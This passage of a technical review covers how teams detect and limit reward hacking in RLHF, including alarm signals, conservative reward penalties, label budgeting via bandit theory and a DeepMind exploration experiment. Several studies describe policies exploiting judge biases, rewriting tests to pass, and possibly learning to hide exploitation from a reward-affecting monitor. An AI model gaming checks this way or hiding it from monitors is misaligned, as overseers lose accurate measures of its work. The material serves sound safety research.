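Measuring how unusual the outputs are could catch habits that every reward model scores highly. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly what helps predict human preferences. They measure how far each answer lies from the starting policy's answers using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the starting answers hardly vary.

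The alarm signal is the share of answers that are more distant than about 99% of the starting policy's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were clear outliers, while the trained policies' normal answers stayed near the starting policy's. The researchers recommend watching this share during training and stopping early when it rises.

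To use this method, a team would have to train this special kind of reward model, because the pattern did not appear in ordinary ones. GPT-4 was used to check for known forms of exploitation, and a new form might not stand out. An answer can also be unusual because it is better, so the signal is a good reason to ask people for comparisons but does not prove a decline.

A team can also track simple features of the text, such as length, copying and the share of answers in list form. Eisenstein and colleagues found the habits in their policies by comparing these features with the labeled data. Such features are easy to measure, but someone has to think of the right ones.

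### Jumps in the proxy reward

A sudden, large rise in proxy reward may mean that the policy has found an exploit or that it has learned something useful, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why for tasks where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. The reward depends only on how many answers the checker accepts. If correct answers fall from 50% to 45% of all answers while accepted wrong ones rise from 5% to 25%, the reward rises from 55% to 70%.

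To see when a policy discovers an exploit, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves, and recorded its scores with and without the bonus. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of those six, the exploit became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps.

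A jump can therefore be a real sign of trouble, but in these runs it came after exploitation had started, and the team would have to react within a few dozen steps to prevent most of the exploitation. Pausing at a fixed step is a poor substitute for an alarm because exploitation starts at very different times for different biases. A pause at step 200 would be too late for some and far too early for others.

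The policy learned to exploit a feature sooner when that feature often appeared in good answers. In instruction following, the use of certain rewarded words was slightly positively associated with success during the first 60 steps, and the policy was exploiting the bonus for them by step 116. Self-praise was negatively associated with success, and the policy began exploiting it at step 478. Ordinary training makes the features of good answers more common, so the policy quickly learns to exploit a bonus for one of them. A team could use this to decide which suspected biases to check first.

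### Do the warnings come before the decline?

A warning sign may appear before exploitation is obvious and still come too late to prevent a fall in true reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide a useful test of this timing in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward and a complete set as the true one. At intervals, they asked the model whether solutions to programming problems were correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept them, and how to exploit those tests. Two AI judges scored its replies, so the check needed few human labels.

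| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Model gets better at judging correctness | 27 |
| Model predicts what the tests accept | 47 |
| True reward peaks | about 100 |
| Model explains how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Sustained exploitation begins | 164 |

All three abilities appeared well before sustained exploitation, but only two appeared before the true reward peaked. The third, the ability to explain an exploit, was the most specific warning and appeared at about the same time as the peak. The true pass rate then fell from 49% to 12%, while the proxy pass rate reached 86%.

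The two earlier signs are harder to interpret, because knowing what is correct and what the tests accept also helps a model write honest programs. Beigi and colleagues found that these abilities remained strong after they switched to the true reward and exploitation subsided, so an alarm based on them would have stayed on while the policy was behaving well. The scores still predicted later exploitation better than the current exploitation rate alone, so they could help a team decide when to collect human comparisons.

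Another approach is to predict trouble before the run begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained coding models in environments with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the outputs used them. How often a model exploited the loophole at the start did not determine that step. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also mattered, and the step varied between runs with the same settings.

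The researchers therefore built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct, exploitative or other answer to each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict eight training setups for a model with 4 billion. The simulator's median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when the same point was estimated from five real runs of each setup.

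A team could use such predictions to book labelers in advance, which would help when vendors need weeks of notice. The labeling should start well before the predicted step, because half the outputs already exploit the reward by that step. The team also needs a way to recognize exploitation in the small runs, which must use the same problems as the large run.

A decline in the model's scores on separate tests of its abilities could also trigger a pause. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when this happens. In a simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting their reward, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Two other rules, stopping when the training loss leveled off and stopping at a fixed point, did much worse. They either stopped many healthy runs or caught only half as many bad ones. These figures don't cover real training, and the method works only if the evaluations measure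 what is going wrong. For example, OpenAI's evaluations did not measure sycophancy before the GPT-4o update in 2025.

The evaluator also has to be independent of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a language model that was not trained on it. The language model revealed more exploitation.

A team can combine free signals with regular human labels. It might collect 100 comparisons every 1,000 steps, then buy several hundred at once if disagreement, unusual outputs or an evaluation raises concern. The regular comparisons would still be useful because every free signal can miss a shared error, but they would be slow on their own. At that rate, collecting the 590 labels needed to detect a fall to 55% would take 5,900 steps, almost as long as an entire round in Wolf's experiment.

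### Penalizing uncertainty instead of asking

A team can also respond to uncertainty by lowering the reward of uncertain outputs and continuing to train. Researchers call this pessimism or conservative optimization. The Cambridge team tested two versions. One used the lowest of the five scores. The other used

$$\text{average score} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

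Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3, so training on the average would favor it. Its variance is 4, so subtracting the variance times $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers its reward to 1. Using the lowest score instead lowers its reward to 2. The second answer's reward stays at 2.5 under both conservative methods, so either would favor it, and the policy would no longer gain reward from one model's mistake.

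In the Cambridge experiments, neither method led to overoptimization when the reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, even with noisy labels. Under reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's gains. Four or five reward models were enough, and the fifth added little.

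Newer methods use other measures of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a range of possible scores and their probabilities, then derives a cautious reward from them. Miao and colleagues penalize answers that are far from the starting policy's answers. On one set of helpfulness prompts, their Llama 2 policy won 50.9% of comparisons against a policy trained on an ensemble's average and lost 13.6%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

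Conservative optimization is enough when the reward models make different mistakes and the policy can improve a lot while its outputs stay similar to those the reward models were trained on. It is especially useful when labels would arrive too late to help. It fails when all the reward models share an error, because the penalty for disagreement is then small where it is needed. It also can't correct wrong labels, because every reward model in the ensemble learns from them.

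A penalty on unfamiliar outputs avoids their risk but never reveals whether they were good, so the policy can miss a better answer. In the example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the score of 7 is right, and otherwise the answer is worth 2. The conservative policy chooses the answer worth 2.5. Learning the true score would gain $0.2 \times (7 - 2.5) = 0.9$ on average, so the team should ask for labels if they cost less than that. Pandora's rule uses the same reasoning.

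Using a signal as a penalty also makes it a less reliable warning sign. With noisy labels, disagreement in the Cambridge experiments rose about 2.5 times during ordinary training but only about 20% when the policy was penalized for it. Some of that difference was real protection, but a policy penalized for disagreement also learns to produce outputs on which the reward models agree, including outputs that they all overrate. Deng and colleagues similarly warn that a model may learn to hide exploitation from a monitor that affects its reward. A team that uses one signal as a penalty should therefore keep another out of the reward, ideally a small stream of human comparisons.

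### Which remedies need the true reward

Some remedies need people, or another source of the true reward, to check every output, while others need them only once. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares these needs in a task where the true reward is easy to calculate. A model gets a set of numbers and must combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The model can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the numbers in the problem, but the researchers can always check the expression against the original puzzle.

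Only two of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to cheat. The team then took models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions involved cheating but passed the team's filter, which checked only the proxy reward. Several of the models then began to cheat within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B was the worst affected, cheating in 96% of its answers by the end.

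Every remedy the researchers tried on that model reduced cheating to below 20%, but the effects on honest performance varied widely. A strict instruction not to change the tests drove the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Reducing the reward for cheating let honest performance recover. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with almost no cheating and a true reward of about 0.78.

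| Remedy | What it needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples | True reward for a fixed dataset | Once, before training |
| Penalize cheating | A way to detect tampering | Throughout training |
| Train on the true reward | True reward for every output | Throughout training |

The penalty didn't require the true reward because a wrong answer could pass only if the model had edited a file, which a simple file comparison reveals. Failing earned nothing and cheating earned $1 - p$, where $p$ was the penalty. An honest attempt therefore had the higher expected reward only if it succeeded more than 75% of the time with $p = 0.25$, or more than 25% of the time with $p = 0.75$. In the experiment, larger penalties suppressed cheating better, and they also reduced it on other programming tasks.

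Human-feedback runs rarely have such a clear test for cheating. Comparing files won't reveal a flattering answer or a misleading summary, so a person often has to judge the output. Checking 15,600 examples once at $0.50 each would cost $7,800. The reinforcement learning stage went through 4,000 problems five times, so if the policy generated eight answers per problem on each pass, checking every answer at the same rate would cost $80,000.

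Checking the starting data is therefore a good use of early labels, but it can't replace checks during training. Two of the eight models learned to cheat without seeing any of o4-mini's examples, so a filter on the starting data would not have stopped them.

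## Bandit algorithms that ask only when unsure, or only a few times

A team can't predict from warning signs how many labels or pauses a run will need. Researchers have proved limits on both for bandit problems, which are simplified models of learning by trial and error. Some bandit algorithms request feedback only when they are uncertain, and others update only a few times. The proofs leave out much of what goes wrong in RLHF, so only some of the lessons apply to it.

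### Regret, duels and confidence intervals

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines, called arms, with random payouts and unknown averages, and plays one arm per round. After $T$ rounds, the player's regret is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payout of the arm played in round $t$. If the best arm pays out 60% of the time and another pays out 50% of the time, each play of the worse arm adds 0.1.

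In a dueling bandit, the player picks two arms and learns only which one won. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) treats RLHF as a dueling bandit with a context. The prompt is the context, the possible answers are the arms, and each label is the result of one duel.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and exactly 60% of the labels favor A. The team's uncertainty shrinks as follows.

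| Labels | 95% confidence interval for the share preferring A |
|---|---|
| 25 | 41% to 79% |
| 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,600 | 57.6% to 62.4% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. After about 92 labels, the interval no longer includes 50%, so the team can stop asking about this pair. If only 52% of people preferred A, excluding 50% would take about 2,400 labels, although choosing wrongly would matter much less.

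The number of labels needed to tell two options apart is generally proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between them. Playing the worse option in the meantime adds $\Delta$ to the regret each round, so the total regret is proportional to $\Delta \times 1/\Delta^2 = 1/\Delta$.

### Asking only about uncertain pairs

Ji and colleagues' algorithm, APPO, extends this reasoning to a huge number of possible answers by assuming that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. A label on one pair then helps to judge every other pair that differs in the same features. If $v$ is the difference between two answers' features, the uncertainty about the pair is

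$$\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top$$

where the sum covers the pairs that people have labeled, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one feature and differences of size 1, the uncertainty is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ labels, or 0.1 after 100 labels and 0.05 after 400. With more features, labels on pairs that differ in length reduce the uncertainty about length but not about tone.

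In each round, APPO does the following:

1. It fits the weights to all the labels so far.
2. It draws one answer at random as a baseline.
3. It estimates how much better every other answer is than the baseline, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the answer with the highest total.
4. If the uncertainty about this pair is at or below a threshold $\Gamma$, it uses the picked answer, requests no label and leaves the policy unchanged.
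5. Otherwise, it replaces the picked answer with one drawn from the current policy, requests a label and updates the policy.

Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most of order $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of queries is at most of order $d^2/\Delta^2$. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, over all prompts, between the best answer and any worse answer.

Each feature needs roughly $1/\Gamma^2$ labels before pairs that differ in it fall below the threshold, so all $d$ features need about $d/\Gamma^2$. APPO sets $\Gamma$ to about $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, which brings the total to about $d^2/\Delta^2$. At that threshold, the possible error in a round without a label is smaller than $\Delta$. Every other answer is at least $\Delta$ worse than the best one, so the picked answer must be the best and the round adds no regret. Only the labeled rounds add regret, and there are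 at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ of them, however long the run lasts.

With 10 features and a gap of 0.1, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 10,000 labels. Halving the gap to 0.05 raises this to 40,000. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the number of labels grows but doesn't give the actual number needed.

The team must know $\Delta$ in advance to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if it is unknown, but with human labelers each trial would use up labels. A language model can also nearly always write an answer only slightly worse than its best one, so the gap $\Delta$ is close to zero and the bound permits an enormous number of queries.

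### An experiment with half the labels

ADPO, the practical version of APPO, trains a language model with DPO and uses a simpler test of uncertainty. It requests a label when the model predicts that two answers differ in reward by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction as if a person had given it. The paper's equation has the inequality reversed, but its text and results match the rule described here. The main experiment used a threshold of 1.5, so ADPO requested a label whenever the model was less than 82% confident.

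Ji and colleagues trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on about 62,000 pairs of answers and measured its average score on six benchmarks.

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO did slightly better than DPO with about half the labels. But DPO made nearly all of its gain with its first 35,700 labels, so stopping there would have saved over 40% of its labels. ADPO's lead came entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. In their conference abstract, Ji and colleagues say only that ADPO matches DPO.

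Most of ADPO's advantage came from training on its own predictions. Versions that skipped the pairs the model was confident about, rather than training on its predictions for them, used 38,000 to 43,000 labels and scored between 58.44 and 58.50, slightly worse than DPO. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4.

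The dataset contained every label before training began, so a query took no time. The experiment therefore tests which labels a run can do without, but not when it should pause. The researchers also acknowledge that their proof for APPO doesn't cover ADPO.

ADPO's test would be risky in a run that was exploiting its reward model. If the model scores a padded answer 3 points above an equally good one, it gives the padded answer a 95% chance of being preferred, so ADPO requests no label. Training on that prediction then strengthens the error. APPO's measure is safer here because it depends on how closely a pair resembles the labeled pairs, not on the gap between the two answers' scores.

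An algorithm that seeks out uncertainty can also fail because of how it chooses pairs to compare. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes an existing method, VPO, on a problem with one answer worth 1 and two worth 0. VPO favors answers whose advantage over a reference is uncertain, but it draws both answers in a pair from the current policy. It can therefore keep comparing the two answers worth 0 and learn nothing about the one worth 1.

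They prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best possible result for $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. They solve this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and updating the reference as well.

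*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* uses the same pairing and measures uncertainty by how much randomly drawn reward models disagree about the pair. Comparing two successive policies also avoids pairs of nearly identical attempts, which become common as a policy grows less random. Google DeepMind has since used uncertainty on a much larger scale.

By contrast, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that an algorithm can achieve regret that grows only with $\log T$ without giving uncertain answers any bonus. However, its bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with one of the problem's constants.

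### Matching uncertainty to the budget

A fixed threshold takes no account of how many labels the team has left. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, let the threshold fall as more of the budget becomes available. Their algorithm requests feedback in round $t$ if

$$\text{width of the confidence interval} \ge \alpha \sqrt{\frac{1}{B(t)}}$$

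where $B(t)$ is the total number of queries released so far, including those already used, and $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the problem.

For a simple bandit with $A$ arms, the rule amounts to asking about an arm only if it has had fewer than about $B(t)/A$ queries. If there are four arms and the team has released 1,000 labels, each arm can have about 250. If the algorithm keeps playing one arm, it stops asking about that arm after 250 labels and saves the other 750. When the team releases another 1,000, the limit rises to 500 per arm.

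Saving labels isn't always useful. The researchers also analyzed a greedy algorithm that asks whenever it has a label left. It does about as well as any algorithm can if contexts arrive at random and the team sets the release schedule in advance. They also prove that when there are no contexts, any strategy with a fixed budget can move all its queries to the start without changing its expected regret. An arm's payouts follow the same distribution throughout, so an early observation is as informative as a late one.

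The greedy algorithm fails if an opponent chooses the contexts in response to what it does. Suppose there are two kinds of prompt, and a label becomes available in half the rounds. The opponent sends the first kind whenever a label becomes available and the second kind otherwise. The greedy algorithm uses every label on the first kind, learns nothing about the second, and has an expected regret of at least $T/4$. Confidence-budget matching stops asking about the first kind once the confidence interval for that kind is narrow enough, so it has labels left for the second, and its regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$.

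Optimization moves a policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates, often ones that people haven't labeled, even though the policy isn't an opponent. This makes the second case a better guide to RLHF than the random one, and it is a reason to hold some labels back.

The results also suggest that weekly label deliveries do little harm. In the bound for simple bandits, the regret term for limited feedback is the sum of $\sqrt{A/B(t)}$ over all rounds. If all $B$ labels are available at the start, the sum is $T\sqrt{A/B}$. If they arrive at a steady rate, it is at most about twice that. But if they all arrive at the end, the regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Knowing the future budget doesn't improve the worst-case growth rate, so for fixed arms a team loses little by planning from the labels it has.

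### Paying for each observation

A budget treats labels as free until they run out. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, instead charge a price $c$ every time the learner observes a reward, and add those payments to its regret:

$$\text{Regret}(n) = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner asks to see that reward and 0 otherwise.

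The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. If the learner skips a query, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use anything new it learns, so a query that wasn't worth making before isn't worth making now.

Charging for feedback makes the worst-case loss much larger. Suppose each query costs $c$ and the average rewards of two arms differ by $\Delta$. Finding the better arm takes about $1/\Delta^2$ queries, which cost $c/\Delta^2$ in total, while ignoring the difference loses up to $n\Delta$ over $n$ rounds. The two losses are equal when $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$, where each is $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. With a million rounds and $c = 1$, that is 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for an ordinary bandit.

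It is hard to decide when to stop, because one more observation rarely changes which arm looks best. A learner that values each query by itself will therefore stop too early. Krueger and colleagues' "mind-changing cost heuristic" instead estimates $m$, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The learner continues to ask if

$$c \times m < \alpha \times \text{expected regret from committing now}$$

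where $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant. If changing the decision would take 200 labels at a price of 0.5 each, and $\alpha$ is 1, the learner asks only if it expects to lose more than 100 by committing. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in price.

For problems with many states, another of their methods sets the number of queries in proportion to the training time left and the value of knowing the reward, divided by the price of a query. It assigns no value to labels for situations that every policy must pass through, such as the opening position in chess, because those labels can't change the choice of policy. A team could apply the same test to a label by asking whether either answer would change what it does next.

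However, the advice to stop asking permanently is wrong for most training runs. It depends on the value of information never rising, but that value can rise when a policy starts producing outputs that nobody has judged. This is why Bewley and Lecue's spacecraft crashed after labeling had stopped. Krueger and colleagues also assume that the learner sees each reward immediately.

### A few well-timed updates

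Clinical trials have similar delays, because doctors treat patients in batches and must wait for the results before changing the treatment. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked how many batches a trial with two treatments needs. Their method gives each treatment to half of the first batch, then compares the averages. If the confidence intervals don't overlap, all later patients get the treatment with the higher average. Otherwise, the next batch is also split in half. If the intervals still overlap before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average.

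They use wide confidence intervals to allow for repeated checks. After 100 patients per treatment in a trial of 10,000, the intervals are about three times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals.

With well-chosen pauses, the worst-case regret for $M$ batches grows as $T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$. The table shows the resulting regret for a million observations, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Observations before each pause | Worst-case regret |
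|---|---|---|
| 1 | no pause | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 | 1,250 |
| Update after every observation | – | 1,000 |

Five batches come within about 25% of continual updating. The number of batches needed to match continual updating grows extremely slowly, with $\log \log T$, where $T$ is the number of observations. The base-2 logarithm of $\log T$ is 3.8 for a million observations and 4.4 for a billion.

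Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the result to any number of arms, dropping clearly inferior arms at each pause. In the standard schedule, each pause comes at

$$t_i = \sqrt{T\, t_{i-1}}, \qquad t_1 = \sqrt{T}$$

so for a million observations, the first three pauses come near 1,000, 31,600 and 178,000. If the arms still look equal after 1,000 observations, the gap between them is probably no more than about $1/\sqrt{1{,}000} = 0.032$. Continuing to 31,600 then costs at most about $31{,}600 \times 0.032$, or 1,000. Each stretch between these pauses has the same maximum cost. A schedule with only a few pauses spaces them slightly further apart, as in the table, so that the final stretch isn't too expensive.

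Equal batches do much worse. With five equal batches, the first has 200,000 observations, half of them on the worse arm. If the arms' average rewards differed by 0.1, regret would reach 10,000 before anyone looked at the results.

Perchet and colleagues tested their schedule in simulations with a gap of 0.1. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 observations, five batches did better than a standard algorithm that used about 50 batches. The standard algorithm usually did better in other conditions, but it would be impractical for many trials. If each batch took six months, their schedule would finish one example trial in a year and a half, while the standard algorithm could take 28 years.

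Gao, Han and colleagues prove that choosing each pause based on the results so far hardly helps in the worst case, where the gap is too small for earlier batches to reveal. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for problems where similar options have similar rewards. Adaptive timing can still help in easier cases, but these results are a good reason not to expect too much from it.

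The conditions are demanding:

- The arms and their average rewards stay the same throughout.
- Observations are independent, and extreme values are rare.
- The learner knows the total number of observations in advance, although newer algorithms avoid this requirement.
- All results from a batch arrive before the next batch begins.
- The learner can remember what it observed about every arm.

The last condition matters because a learner with little memory needs more batches. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner with $K$ arms and $W$ bits of memory needs at least on the order of $K/W$ batches to keep regret near the minimum. A team that keeps all its labels, as in the most reliable version of Wolf's experiment, shouldn't have this problem.

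Gao, Han and colleagues show that the number of batches must grow roughly with $\log T$ if the goal is instead the lowest regret when the gap is large enough to find quickly. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies contexts in which the learner doesn't know how clearly the best option stands out. It finds that about $\log \log T$ batches are necessary and sufficient to avoid a large penalty for not knowing this.

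Batching reduces the number of pauses but not the number of labels, since the learner still observes every result. APPO skips most labels but may have to pause for one in any round. A team that wants fewer labels and fewer pauses would need to combine the two approaches, as Schlaginhaufen's algorithm does by requesting batches of informative pairs at growing intervals.

### When the reward model or the labels are wrong

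The proofs for APPO assume that some weighting of the features gives the true reward exactly. For a language model, *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the features might be the numbers the model computes just before its last layer. But if none of the features shows whether an answer is true, no number of labels can teach the reward model to reward truth. More labels would still reduce its uncertainty about how to weight the features it has, so APPO would stop asking for feedback while the policy wrote convincing falsehoods.

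The proofs also assume that labels are right on average. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out what happens when they aren't. In each of $K$ rounds, $M$ labelers compare the policy's output with one from a fixed reference policy. The total error in each labeler's preference probabilities over the run is at most $\omega$. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that could do more damage if wrong, and its regret is of order

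$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{M}} + \omega$$

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and each labeler's probabilities are off by one percentage point in every round, so $\omega$ is 100. With one labeler, both terms are 100. With four labelers, the first term falls to 50 but the second stays at 100. No algorithm can remove the effect of the bias in the worst case.

Treating biased labels as unbiased can be far worse, with regret of up to the smaller of $\omega\sqrt{K}$ and $K$. In the example both are 10,000, so an average error of one percentage point could, in the worst case, ruin the whole run. This shows why a team should check its labels for bias before relying on a rule that assumes they have none, though the bound omits constants and so doesn't predict the actual regret. The OpenAI labelers who favored copied summaries in 2019 had a bias much larger than one point.

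### Regret during training or the quality of the final policy

Regret is the total reward lost to poor choices during learning. That measure makes sense in a clinical trial, where each choice affects a patient. In most training runs, the intermediate outputs go only to labelers and the reward model, so the policy the team finally releases is what matters. Researchers measure its quality with simple regret, the gap in reward between the final choice and the best one.

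The two goals favor different ways of collecting data. Suppose one style of answer succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and the team can test 1,000 answers.

| Answers tested in the better and worse style | Regret during testing | Chance that the worse style looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 950 and 50 | 5 | 8% |
| 500 and 500 | 50 | 0.07% |

The equal split has ten times the regret but is over a hundred times less likely to end in the wrong choice. Krueger and colleagues cite a general theorem that an algorithm with very low cumulative regret can't also have very low simple regret. They add that when observations are expensive, the problem is almost entirely to identify the best arm.

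Minimizing simple regret therefore favors collecting more labels on rival outputs, even ones the current policy would rarely choose. It also doesn't require distinguishing near-ties. A team that will accept a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can stop collecting labels when its uncertainty is below $\varepsilon$, without knowing the smallest gap $\Delta$.

Li and colleagues give bounds for both goals, again assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the algorithm chooses both the prompts and the answers to label, the final policy's shortfall after $T$ labels is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If users supply the prompts and receive the answers, cumulative regret is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$.

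The constant $\kappa$ measures how little a label reveals when one answer is much better than the other. It is 4 if all answers are equally good, but about 150 if their rewards can differ by 5 points. With a 5-point gap, people choose the better answer over 99% of the time, so the labels barely show how much better it is.

The standard schedule for batched bandits pauses after 1,000 observations out of a million, mainly to avoid using a bad arm for long. If only the final choice between two fixed options mattered, the team could split the labels equally between them and collect them all in one batch, without pausing. In RLHF, the main reason to pause is that the outputs that most need labels don't exist until the policy has changed. The $\log \log T$ result doesn't cover this, so we can't conclude from it that four or five rounds of feedback are enough.

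Cumulative regret still matters when a company learns from its users' ratings, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, because every bad answer reaches someone. It can also matter in private training, because a poor policy in the middle of a run can make the final one worse. Wolf's team found that policies often failed to recover when training continued from a badly overoptimized one. Bandit proofs don't account for this damage because, in a bandit problem, playing a bad arm doesn't make the other arms worse.

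## Updating after every 64 labels: Google DeepMind's experiment

A language model in training keeps producing new options, unlike a bandit problem, where the options never change. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which a team at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, compares four ways of timing and choosing labels for such a model, using only simulated labels. By updating the policy after every 64 labels and asking about the most informative pairs, the team needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result of collecting 200,000 at the start. Even with frequent labels, the online runs collapsed until the team changed how the policy learned from its scores.

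### Four schedules on one pipeline

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model. It had been trained to imitate good answers but not yet on preferences. The team had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarization. The prompts came in batches of 64, and each prompt received one label.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human preferences simulated the human feedback. It scored two answers and sampled its choice using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so unlike Gao's gold model, it sometimes chose the answer with the lower score.

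| Method | Source of the labeled outputs | Reward model and policy | Pair to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Trained once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the last round | Retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Adjusted after every 64 labels | Random |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Adjusted after every 64 labels | Most disputed by an ensemble |

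The periodic method keeps all its labels and restarts the policy each round, like the most reliable version in Wolf's experiment. The online method never restarts the policy. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 answers, and the simulator compares two of them. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the simulator's 64 choices, then trains the policy on the labeled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It repeats the policy training on 64 more prompts without asking for labels. The reward model therefore scores 2,048 answers for every 64 labels, or 32 per label.

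The methods differ in more than timing, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the gain comes from asking more often. The offline and periodic policies trained on random pairs of answers instead of the best and worst of 16. They also lacked the change that prevented collapse. On the other hand, the team gave them help that would take extra labels in a real run. It saved a copy of the policy every 160 steps and kept the one the simulator rated highest on 1,000 test prompts. In a full offline run, this selection took about 20,000 judgments outside the label budget.

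### Choosing the pair that would teach the most

The information-directed method adds 100 small networks to the reward model. Each separately estimates how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another. Part of each network is random and never changes, so their estimates differ at first and gradually converge as labels are added. All of them use the main model's internal representation of the text, and together they increase its parameter count by well under 5%.

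Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. The program computes the variance of each pair's 100 estimates and sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulator.

Suppose all 100 networks give answer A a 50% chance of beating answer B. The variance is zero because they all predict that people would be evenly split, and one more label would add little information. For another pair, half the networks estimate 90% and the other half 10%. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would be evidence for one estimate over the other. ADPO requests a label whenever the predicted preference is close to even, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

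One prompt in the paper asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

This method chooses which pair to label but doesn't decide when a label is needed. It requests one for every prompt, even if the networks agree about all 120 pairs. Like any ensemble, it can't detect an error that all its members share.

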